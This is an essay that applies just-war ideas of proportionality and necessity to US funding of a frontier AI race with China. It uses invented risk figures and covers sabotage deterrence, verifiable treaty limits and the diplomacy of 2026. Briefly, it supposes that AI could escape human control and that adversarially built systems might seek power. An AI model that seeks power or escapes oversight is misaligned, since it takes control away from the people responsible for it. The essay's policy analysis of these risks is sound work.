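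British leaders in 1940 had no reason to dwell on this limit, because their bombers could ruin cities but not wipe out humanity. The limit matters far more for frontier AI, because some of its developers name human extinction among the risks.

The limit is also hard to obey because a government in an emergency has little time, poor information and frightened officials, so it is worse than usual at predicting the effects of its own measures. It may avert one disaster by causing a bigger one and find out too late. The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced an unusually clear case of this problem when they had to work out whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

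### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough, the reactions might heat the next layer of air and spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

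Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, thought almost at once that the atmosphere could not be set on fire. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that his colleague Emil Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible."

Very hot air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, because its electrons give off radiation that passes through the air and escapes. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists concluded that these losses always outweigh the gains. Where they lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as that every direct hit between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the temperature where the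 margin was smallest. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to consume roughly a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, whereas the first bombs each consumed about a kilogram.

The three scientists finished their report a year after the first test, although earlier calculations had already satisfied the project's leaders. They ended by asking for further work, because their argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

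In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a more troubling version of the story, based on an interview with Compton. In her account, the scientists would have stopped if the odds of vaporising the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and they went ahead because the calculated odds were slightly lower. But Bethe thought such a catastrophe was impossible, and the 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost without estimating a probability. Buck may have misunderstood Compton.

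Suppose, though, that the threshold was real. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. If only the people then alive counted, a bomb that ended the war one day sooner would have justified the risk. But Compton's remark about Nazi slavery suggests that he thought extinction much worse than the sum of the individual deaths, and anyone who agrees with him needs a far lower threshold.

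The physicists could settle the question because they understood the forces involved well enough to calculate a limit. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for loss of control over AI. Expert calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not react. The fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone.

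Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wanted a much stricter standard. He worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea, and he saw only weak arguments for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe". He admitted that nuclear physics was not his field, and the test did not ignite the sea. His rule is too strict to be useful, since doing nothing can also risk catastrophe. Assuming the worst when in doubt is a better guide, and it fits Walzer's view that leaders may not be optimistic about risks they impose on others.

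The physicists seem to have settled the matter among themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, found no evidence that they ever raised it with civilian leaders in Washington.

### The test as an inequality

What matters for proportionality is how much the funding changes each danger. Funding for frontier AI passes the test if:

fall in the chance of domination × harm of domination ≥ rise in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe

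As a hypothetical example, suppose that the funding cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 20 percent to 10 percent and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 8 percent. If domination counts as 50 units of harm and catastrophe as 100, the funding averts 5 units of expected harm (0.10 × 50) and creates 3 (0.03 × 100), so it passes the proportionality test.

The harm figures are easier to judge as a choice between gambles. Anyone who accepts 50 for domination and 100 for catastrophe should be indifferent between certain domination and a 50% chance of catastrophe. A reader who would prefer certain domination thinks a catastrophe is more than twice as bad. Given the probabilities assumed for the funding decision, the funding is proportionate as long as a catastrophe is no more than three and a third times as bad as domination.

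The result depends on the ratio between the two changes in probability, not on their size. A programme with half the effect on both dangers would avert 2.5 units and impose 1.5, and still pass. A defender therefore cannot rescue a failing programme by proposing a smaller version. If the money made a catastrophe less likely, for instance by paying for safety research, there would be no added danger to weigh.

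Fairly modest changes to the invented figures reverse the verdict.

| Change to the example | Harm averted | Harm imposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Passes |
| The chance of domination falls only to 16 percent | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| One catastrophe in ten is extinction, which counts as 1,000 | 5 | 5.7 | Fails |
| There is a one-in-four chance that the risk of catastrophe rises by 12 points instead of 3 | 5 | 5.25 | Fails |
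| Risk to bystanders counts double | 5 | 5.4 | Fails |
| Domination is permanent and counts as 90 | 9 | 3 | Passes |

The smaller effect on domination is quite plausible, given how much private investors already spend and how Beijing might respond. In that case, American funding could add as much danger as before while providing less protection. If the other figures stay the same, the funding must lower the chance of domination by at least six percentage points to be proportionate.

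Walzer would distrust this arithmetic. He declined to put probabilities on his own wager about bombing Germany. When he imagined killing 278,966 civilians (a number he made up) to save an unknown but probably larger number of people, he called it a "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act". But he was attacking deliberate killing. A legislature that funds a dangerous technology is closer to a commander who foresees deaths without intending them, and it cannot avoid weighing the danger averted against the danger created. Arithmetic with invented figures cannot settle what Congress should do, but it helps people on each side see what they must believe for their position to hold.

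### Whether subjugation can be compared with extinction

Walzer did not find the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" believable, because he could hardly imagine that anyone really preferred a nuclear holocaust to the expansion of Soviet power. He thought nuclear deterrence was attractive because it seemed able to prevent both. A crash programme for AGI is less attractive because it succeeds only if it builds the system that might escape control, whereas deterrence succeeds if nobody ever uses the weapons.

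In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on conventional defence than to keep its existing deterrent. His argument rests on the principle that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. The principle holds as long as the increase in likelihood is not significantly greater than the decrease and no other disadvantages outweigh the gain.

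This principle does not rule out the funding in the invented example, because declining to fund would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 points and raise the chance of domination by significantly more, 10 points. But McMahan also says that people should accept a larger rise in the chance of domination the worse they think the other outcome is. So his view of AI funding would depend on how much worse extinction is than domination.

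One of his arguments concerns people who are already alive. If the Soviets won, anyone who would rather die than live under their rule could still choose death, but after a nuclear war, those who would rather live under Soviet rule would probably have no such choice. He concludes that people who care about liberty should fear nuclear war more than a Soviet victory. The argument is weaker against the tyranny that Aschenbrenner feared, in which machines might watch people closely enough to stop them from choosing death.

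The other argument is that extinction would prevent all later generations. One objection is that people who are never born lose nothing, whereas people born under tyranny lose a great deal. McMahan answers with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union had come to dominate the world, different couples would have met and had children at different times. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without Soviet rule, so if their lives were worth living, Soviet rule would not have made them worse off. The reason to prefer a future of free people must then be that the world as a whole would be better, whoever lived in it. By that standard, whether there are future people at all matters even more than whether they are free.

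McMahan also gives a direct reason for wanting future people to exist. Most of us think it wrong to create a child who would have nothing but misery, because the life would be bad for that child. If so, a good life must be good for the person who lives it, and anyone who thinks we have reason to benefit people has some reason to create good lives. A critic can object that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off. McMahan replies with the example of a policy that gives living people small benefits but lowers the quality of life for centuries afterwards. The policy also changes who is born, so it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet choosing it seems plainly wrong.

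On its own, the argument implies that failing to settle a second planet could be as bad as extinction, since it might prevent as many good lives, and hardly anyone thinks it would be. McMahan therefore adds that extinction would end the development of human culture and make what living people are doing much less meaningful, since they count on others to continue it.

Philosophers dispute whether there is any reason to create happy people, but the case against funding does not depend on giving the future a very large weight. If extinction counts as 1,000 units of harm and other catastrophes as 100, and if one catastrophe in ten is extinction, the average harm is 190 units. The funding then imposes an expected harm of 5.7 units and fails the proportionality test. Giving extinction unlimited weight would be a mistake, because a government would then have to accept any amount of tyranny to remove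 the tiniest chance of it.

The gap narrows if domination would last. McMahan assumed that Soviet rule would end some day, whereas the strongest version of the rivalry argument is that AI could make a tyranny permanent. Extinction would destroy the whole value of the future, and permanent domination would destroy some share of it. With the invented probabilities, the funding is proportionate if that share is at least 30 percent.

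People will differ about the share. Most people in China today surely have lives worth living, and many are much better off than their grandparents were. A world ruled permanently the way Beijing has treated the Uyghurs would be far worse, and a world in which most people wished they had never been born would be worse than extinction. Defenders of the funding who rely on permanence should describe the rule they expect, because "domination" covers all three cases and the verdict depends on which one they mean.

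### Choosing without reliable numbers

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the surveys of AI researchers record judgements, not measurements.

Uncertainty about the danger can change the result. Suppose an official's best guess is that funding raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 points, but there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 12. The average rise is then 5.25 points, and the funding narrowly fails, although it would pass on the official's best guess. A planner who uses only the most likely figure will understate the danger whenever the worst possibilities are much worse than the typical one. The benefit is uncertain too, but funding cannot remove more than the 20 percent chance of domination.

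The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed that people who can rank the dangers they face, but cannot put reliable numbers on them, should choose whichever option has the lower chance of any disaster. Kavka used this rule to defend nuclear deterrence. It is about the most favorable rule a supporter of AI funding could ask for, because it ignores how much worse one disaster is than another. In the invented example, assuming that at most one of the two disasters can happen, the total chance of disaster is 25 percent without funding and 18 percent with it, so the rule favors funding.

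McMahan objects to Kavka that a ranking is often not enough to apply the rule. Someone who knew only the order of the four probabilities in the example would know that catastrophe with funding (8 percent) is less likely than domination without it (20 percent), which favours funding. They would also know that catastrophe without funding (5 percent) is less likely than domination with it (10 percent), which favours restraint. To decide, they would need to know which gap is bigger, but the rule is meant for people who do not know that.

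Weighing the two dangers requires estimating their sizes, however roughly. Publishing a range would at least let outsiders check whether the case for spending holds under the pessimistic estimates, the kind Teller's colleagues used.

### Norway and the claims of bystanders

Total risk can look acceptable when we ignore who bears it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, and together with China it has a little over a fifth, so about four fifths of humanity are bystanders to their rivalry.

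If risk to bystanders counts double, the 3 units of risk that the funding imposes become 5.4, because four fifths of that risk falls on bystanders. That is more than the 5 units averted, so the funding fails the proportionality test. It also fails at any weight above about 1.8. Walzer's account of Norway in 1940 helps to explain why risk to bystanders might deserve extra weight.

Churchill told the British cabinet that Britain had "more to gain than to lose" from a German attack on Norway. The Norwegians apparently did not think the same was true for them, because they repeatedly refused to let British troops cross their country. British army planners had proposed sending those troops to help Finland against the Soviet Union, but only one battalion would have reached Finland, while three divisions would have guarded the railway and taken over the Swedish iron mines on the way.

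Walzer thinks that Churchill's plea on behalf of small nations would have been a fair way to urge Norway to join the war, but that it did not justify acting without Norway's consent. Britain's good cause could strengthen its claims against Germany, but the plan endangered Norwegians, who had done nothing to weaken their own claim to be left alone. Even a foolish choice to stay neutral would not have made them "the resources of the righteous". Walzer adds that Britain could not suspend Norwegians' rights only temporarily if they were killed as a result.

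In 1918 Admiral Beatty, who commanded the main British fleet, had rejected a similar scheme, saying that the Norwegians would probably resist and that shedding their blood would be as bad a crime as any the Germans had committed. In 1940 the British went ahead but could not protect the country they had exposed. They held the port of Narvik briefly, then evacuated their troops and left Norway under German occupation.

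The parallel with AI is loose, because American funding would not violate anybody's territory and the danger it adds would fall on Americans as well. The closest similarity is that in both cases one government accepts a risk on another people's behalf. The total in the inequality may combine a large gain for some people with a net loss for others. Suppose Chinese domination would be a harm of 50 units to an American but only 20 to a Kenyan, whose government already has to live with powerful foreigners. If the funding averts 5 units of harm for the American and 2 for the Kenyan, and imposes 3 on each, the American gains 2 units and the Kenyan loses 1.

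The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would rule out a policy like that. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars meet this test fairly well, since most people who might die in a crash also benefit from roads and ambulances. Frontier AI could meet it too if bystanders shared in new medicines and cheaper goods. But those benefits would mostly come from AI itself, whether or not the US government paid to develop it first.

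### Whether bystanders would suffer under a dominating power

Defenders can reply that bystanders have as much to lose from Chinese domination as anyone else. Walzer accepts that Hitler threatened every small country in Europe, neutral or not. A government with permanent control of the world's strongest AI would not limit its domination to the United States. On this view, Kenyans are not really bystanders, and Kenya gets protection without paying for it.

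This reply has force, but it also shows that the double weight rests on an assumption. If bystanders' gains also counted double, the funding would avert 9 units and impose 5.4, and it would pass again. Doubling the risks alone makes sense only if it is worse for a government to endanger people than to fail to protect them from another government. Most people accept some difference of this kind, since a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others. McMahan rejects the extreme view that we are never responsible for what we fail to prevent, but a factor of two is a much more moderate position.

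The reply also compares Chinese domination with freedom, but an American programme would make American dominance more likely, so for many countries the relevant comparison is between two dominant powers. McMahan made this point about the Cold War, noting that American governments had respected liberty far more than Soviet leaders had at home, but not in the poorer countries that depended on them. He asked whether it would be better to be a dissident in Communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah. One could fairly object that the two powers are less alike now, but a Kenyan might still see less difference between them than an American does.

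Other bystanders would benefit much more from an American lead. Taiwan is a democracy that China claims, and its people might reasonably judge Chinese domination to be almost as harmful as a catastrophe. Japan and South Korea might also accept some added risk from AI in return for an American lead. Because bystanders' interests differ, Washington has reason to ask their governments instead of calculating those interests for them. Britain did ask Norway, and Norway's refusal made the later British plan so hard to defend.

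On Walzer's account, a government in a real supreme emergency could override a neutral country's refusal. A president who overrode other countries' objections to an AI race would likewise need to prove that the emergency was that extreme, and the evidence available in late 2026 does not prove it.

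## Necessity: whether a less dangerous policy would do

In the invented example, funding the race passed the proportionality test because it averted 5 units of expected harm and imposed 3. But that calculation compares the race with doing nothing, and the US government has other options. It can protect American models from theft, restrict chip sales, pay for testing, threaten to sabotage a dangerous Chinese project, or negotiate limits.

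The fourth premise of the rivalry argument is that none of these alternatives would be good enough, and officials seldom defend it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close in November 2026, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Calling a lead the best defence implicitly compares it with others, such as better-protected networks.

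### Why "no other way" is too crude

In ordinary English, a harm is necessary if there is no other way to avert the threat. If you can stop an attacker from killing you either by killing her or by breaking her leg, you must break her leg. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, agrees about this case but argues that the simple rule fails once the options differ in other ways.

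The options may endanger different people. Suppose you could stop the attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Either shot would hurt her equally, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander, so you should aim at the arm. Harm to everyone therefore counts, and Lazar gives more moral weight to an injury to a bystander than to the same injury to the attacker.

The options may also differ in how well they work. Suppose disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 50 percent chance of saving you, while shooting her dead has a 90 percent chance. A rule requiring the least harmful method that might work would give your life almost no weight, because you would have to disarm her even if that had only a 10 percent chance of success.

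Suppose a rule lets you take the best proportionate chance of survival and then requires the least harmful way of getting it. If disarming an attacker worked 85 percent of the time, this rule would let you kill her to raise your chance of survival by five percentage points. Requiring the less harmful option whenever its chance of success is "similar" doesn't help much, because someone must decide what counts as similar, and at that cutoff a small difference in the odds would again determine whether you may kill her.

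Lazar therefore drops the thresholds and compares the options in pairs, by the risk each imposes and the risk each averts. An option is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful alternative, the extra harm it averts justifies the extra risk it imposes. He illustrates this with pairs of numbers, where the first is the harm inflicted and the second is the harm averted.

| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 |
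|---|---|---|
| A | [10, 10] | [11, 10] |
| B | [10, 10] | [15, 14] |

In situation A, option 2 inflicts one more unit of harm and averts nothing extra, so it is unnecessary on any account of necessity. In situation B, option 2 averts more harm, so a leader who cared only about stopping the threat would choose it. But it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. One of those five units achieves nothing, so Lazar rejects the option for the same reason as in situation A.

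More than one option can pass the necessity test. If option 2 in situation B averted 16 units instead of 14, the defender could choose either option, and Lazar thinks someone reluctant to do harm could properly choose the milder, less effective one. Showing that a race was necessary in Lazar's sense would show that it was permissible, but Congress could still decline to fund it, whereas politicians use "necessary" to mean that they have no choice.

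### What a government can reasonably be expected to know

Suppose you shoot an attacker, not knowing that a hidden button under your desk would have raised a barrier between you. Lazar thinks the shooting was necessary, because a reasonable person with your evidence would have seen no milder option that worked as well. He calls counting every unknown fact "a very short route to pacifism", since there is nearly always some exact shot that would disable an attacker without killing her, and so lethal defence would almost never be necessary.

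Under the same standard, a lucky outcome does not justify a reckless choice. In another of his examples, a defender throws a grenade when a single rifle shot would have been enough. By chance nobody dies, but the grenade was still unnecessary. Likewise, if the United States raced to superintelligence and nothing went wrong, that would not show that it had needed to race.

Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available. Someone facing a gunman has a few seconds to decide, whereas Congress has months, along with agencies and research staff whose job is to look for options. A department that has never studied whether outsiders could verify a limit on AI training can't claim to be like the man who didn't know about the button.

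The less sure defenders are that a threat is real and unjustified, the more weight they must give to the harm they risk, and the less to the harm they hope to avert. Soldiers are usually much less certain than a person under attack at home. Lazar concedes that the ordinary standard would forbid most killing in war, and concludes that necessity must be more permissive in war than in self-defence. Hegseth's instruction to judge risk "as if we were at war" would extend that looser standard to the Pentagon. But the United States and China are at peace, and the evidence that Beijing plans to dominate other countries with AI is thin, so the stricter standard fits better.

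### How necessity differs from proportionality

Lazar says proportionality compares an option with doing no harm at all, even when that is impossible, while necessity compares it only with the other available options. In one of his cases, an attacker is about to break your wrist, and your foot is on a pressure pad. If you leave it there, a dart will kill him. If you lift it, another dart will put him in hospital for a year. Lifting your foot passes the necessity test, since it is the milder of your two options and works just as well. It is still disproportionate, because saving a wrist doesn't justify putting someone in hospital for a year.

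Cases like this are rare. Lazar shows that whenever a defender has at least one proportionate option, including doing nothing, any option that passes the necessity test is also proportionate. Necessity is therefore usually the more demanding condition. A proportionate but unnecessary harm would be justified if no better option existed, so anyone who wants to justify a harmful policy has a motive to leave out better options.

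### A race compared with a safer package

Suppose that instead of funding the race, Washington paid to defend American networks and models and to develop tools for verifying limits on AI, and offered to hold back if China verifiably did the same. Suppose this package lowered the chance of Chinese domination from 20 percent to 13 percent, averting 3.5 units of harm, but raised the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point because some defensive work makes AI more capable, adding 0.5 units.

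In Lazar's notation, which lists the risk imposed and then the harm averted, the race is [3, 5] and the package is [0.5, 3.5]. Both are better than doing nothing. But the race imposes 2.5 more units of risk to avert only 1.5 more units of harm, so it is proportionate but unnecessary. This holds even if its supporters are right that nothing else protects the country from China as well.

Other figures would reverse the result.

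| Change to the example | Extra harm the race averts | Extra risk it imposes | Is the race necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| The package lowers the chance of domination only to 16 percent | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Domination is permanent and counts as 90 units, not 50 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| The race raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 point, not 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
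| Risk to bystanders counts double | 1.5 | 4.5 | No |
| Washington races and defends its networks too | 2.25 | 2.5 | No, narrowly |

A defender of the race will probably prefer the last row, since Washington can race and protect its networks at once. The row assumes that network defence alone lowers the chance of domination to 17 percent, at no added risk, and that racing then halves it. If network defence alone lowered the chance to 16 percent or less, the combination would pass.

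The offer of restraint matters more than any other part of the package. Without it and the tools to verify it, only network defence would remain, which averts 1.5 units. The race would avert 3.5 more units than that and impose 3 more, so it would be necessary. If these figures are roughly right, the case against racing depends on whether Beijing might accept a limit and keep to it. Cheap defensive measures are worth having, but they would not make the race unnecessary by themselves.

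### What Washington can do alone

The first step is to protect AI models' weights from theft. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a widely used scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out a determined operation by a leading state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. If a government paid for faster AI development before improving security, China might steal the resulting models.

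Better security would help even if the danger from China were smaller than officials fear, since it protects hospitals and banks from criminals. But nobody knows whether AI will eventually help attackers more than defenders, and better security would not stop a Chinese company from building a better model on its own.

Export controls address the danger by slowing China's progress in AI. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese buyers had placed few orders, and that China's own chipmakers were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again that same week, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

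If Bessent is right about those years, the race is harder to justify, because the chip shortage already achieves much of what defenders expect from public money. Controls also don't make American developers hurry. But they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips, which Bessent thinks explains the weak orders, and more efficient algorithms will slowly make the controls less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing one's competitors as part of racing, and Beijing probably sees it that way too. Even so, a policy that slows one side is less likely to cause an accident than one that speeds up the other.

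Public funding for safety research and testing aims to lower the chance of catastrophe. Companies have good reason to spend too little on this work because other developers can use the results without paying for them, which is the standard argument for government funding. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to an alignment team that it disbanded in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

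Safety research does little to prevent a Chinese lead, so it can't replace racing for someone whose only worry is China. But if it made every model built by Washington or its rivals less dangerous, a government could reduce risk by combining it with any other policy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent a race without requiring trust. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would warn the others that it would disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing data centres. If everyone believed the threats, nobody would start such a project.

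Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this isn't racing, because it slows both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would cost much less than a huge investment in winning and be less likely to fail. It might also give safety research and diplomacy more time.

Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would stay stable. Saboteurs can damage a data centre, but they can't stop the steady improvement in chips and algorithms, so each year a smaller and better-hidden project could build the same system. Security at important sites will also improve, perhaps because AI systems will find and fix weaknesses. Even in wartime, states have rarely done severe damage with cyberattacks. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a nuclear-armed rival because it wrongly believed the rival was training a superintelligence.

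The threat also works only if the other side already believes it. Leaders who thought superintelligence was science fiction would not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it, so they might continue development until they were attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals who rely on deterrence may build AI systems designed to prevail over an enemy, which could be more likely to seek power. They can't say whether deterrence carries a greater risk of nuclear war than a race does, and they don't recommend it for now.

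Sabotage also conflicts with the plan to protect American models. Deterrence requires each side to be able to reach the other's projects, which good security is meant to prevent. The US government could try to secure its weights against copying while leaving its buildings open to attack, but any president would find that hard to explain. Deterrence is therefore better treated as an alternative to some of the other measures than as an addition to them. On present evidence it seems more dangerous than a package of defence and negotiation, so the package makes it unnecessary as well.

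### Limits that both sides can check

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would avert more danger than anything either could do alone, because it would reduce both the risk of losing and the risk of an accident. It is also the only option that Washington can't choose on its own. Lazar describes a similar case in which three people each face a different killer. Alone, each can survive only by killing their attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone.

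Lazar says that subduing the attackers isn't an option for any one of the three defenders, because it works only if the others join in. Each can only ask the others to help, so whether killing is necessary depends on the evidence that they would. If two of them have good reason to expect cooperation and the third has none, killing might be necessary for the third and unnecessary for the other two. So nobody can blame Washington for failing to choose a treaty that Beijing would have refused, but one can blame it for not making a serious offer. The more evidence there is that Beijing would accept, the harder it is to call a race necessary.

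Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say such a treaty would need both a way to verify that each side is complying and a way to penalise cheating. Verification looks possible for now, since the computing centres that train frontier models are hard to hide. Inspections might expose trade or military secrets, so researchers are looking for methods that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a side is complying. Enforcement looks harder, because hardly anyone has proposed concrete penalties for breaking an AI treaty, and economic sanctions may be too weak if cheating could secure a permanent lead.

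Verification may get harder over time, as better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems in smaller data centres that inspectors would miss. That is a reason to fund verification tools early, even for someone who expects the talks to fail.

Governments could also agree on less than a cap. They could require the same tests before release, share research on preventing misuse, or warn each other about accidents. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), favours a light framework of this kind. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and a joint response to emergencies. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human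 oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Greminger points out that rivals have cooperated before, on the ozone layer, nuclear proliferation and, recently, cybercrime. These examples show that hostile governments can sign treaties, but they are easier cases than frontier AI. A country that stops making an ozone-depleting chemical can buy a substitute, and a country that signs a cybercrime treaty gives up nothing its armed forces want.

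### What the talks of 2026 produced

Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, recounts that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. At the White House in September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a memorandum to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they also scheduled a November dialogue on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's rejection of guardrails in public at the same time.

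On 10 November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI launch major military actions on its own.

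None of this limits how powerful a model either country may build. The military promise covers only "major" actions, and an outsider can't easily see whether a person really approved a strike. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

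The talks are still the kind of evidence Lazar's example calls for. Beijing has agreed to an incident channel and to discuss testing, so it is now wrong to claim that China will never cooperate on AI. It remains unknown whether Beijing would accept a real limit, because neither side has publicly offered one. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Washington could offer to let inspectors verify a limit on the largest training runs, and it would lose little if Xi refused. Congress would learn more from his answer about whether a race is necessary than from another hearing.

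### When only one side holds back

The best reply to all this is that agreements on AI are hard to verify, and a country that holds back while its rival cheats may lose everything. Kritski and Almeida, who favour regulation, report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that both governments have this worry. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute made this argument in reply to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

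History partly supports the reply. Kritski and Almeida cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as proof that fear can produce global rules against a dangerous technology. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States, which had already ended its own programme, did not learn the full extent of the Soviet one for nearly two decades.

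The United States remained secure despite the deception because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would also deter a country with superior AI, the United States could survive being deceived about AI too. The reply is strongest for someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive, but on that view an accident would be as final as a defeat.

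The invented figures give a rough idea of how much trust in China the package requires. If the package averts nothing when China cheats, the race becomes necessary once the chance of cheating reaches about 29 percent. If being cheated is instead much worse than doing nothing, doubling the chance of domination from 20 to 40 percent, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Few people would bet heavily that the chance of cheating is lower than that.

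Early detection raises the chance of being cheated that Washington could tolerate, to as much as 18 percent if inspectors caught the cheating soon enough to keep the chance of domination at 24 percent. Good verification would also make cheating less tempting. American companies lead by several months, so they could stop for part of that time and resume without falling behind if Washington noticed a breach quickly. That margin would shrink if AI started to speed up its own development.

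So the reply works against an unconditional pause and against a treaty that nobody can check, but it is much weaker against an offer that takes effect in stages, with inspections at each stage and a clear right to resume. Defenders of the race most fear what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the follower keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Conditional restraint prevents this by making the leader's pause depend on what the follower does.

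### Whether last resort adds anything

Just war theory traditionally calls a requirement like this last resort, which means that a state may go to war only after peaceful means have failed. Taken literally, the rule would forbid every war because, as Walzer observed, nobody can ever know that they have reached the last option, since "there is always something else to do". Read the same way, it would forbid Congress to fund any risky AI programme until diplomats had tried every possible treaty, which nobody seriously demands.

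Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, argues that philosophers should drop the requirement of last resort. He imagines a state that could achieve a just aim by war or by economic sanctions, with the same chance of success, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. Most versions of last resort would still require sanctions because they are peaceful. The example is plausible, since researchers have blamed the 1990s sanctions on Iraq for a very large number of deaths, though the figures are disputed. Giving peaceful means time to work can also make things worse if the enemy uses the time to arm.

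A more sensible version tells leaders to choose the option that does the least harm for the same result. Aloyo accepts this but thinks it adds nothing, because the philosopher Thomas Hurka had already included it in proportionality. Hurka's proportionality test requires leaders to choose the least harmful of the options whose benefits outweigh their harms.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke disagrees in a reply to Uwe Steinhoff, who also wanted to merge necessity and proportionality. Suppose you see children suffering from the heat in a locked car, and you smash the window with somebody's valuable antique war club. The damage is proportionate, since the children matter far more than the club. But if you also had a house brick that would have worked as well, using the club was unnecessary. Proportionality depends on how much the children matter compared with the club, while necessity depends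 mostly on facts about the tools, such as whether the brick would break the glass in time.

She also uses an English criminal case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The jury accepted that the killing was necessary for the sailors to survive until rescue, but the court rejected the claim that it was the lesser evil.

The disagreement is partly about labels, since Hurka's second step gives much the same answers as Lazar's pairs. But Uniacke is right to keep the questions apart, at least for a government. An official who checks only whether a policy does more good than harm will approve the race in the invented example, since 5 is more than 3, without asking whether a less dangerous policy would do. Separating the questions also helps because people who would never agree on how bad Chinese domination would be might agree on whether export controls are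 slowing Chinese companies.

Uniacke points out that a claim of necessity is incomplete unless it specifies what the thing is necessary for. A race may well be necessary for the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump wants, since no treaty or firewall would give America that, but it is much less clearly necessary for preventing Chinese domination.

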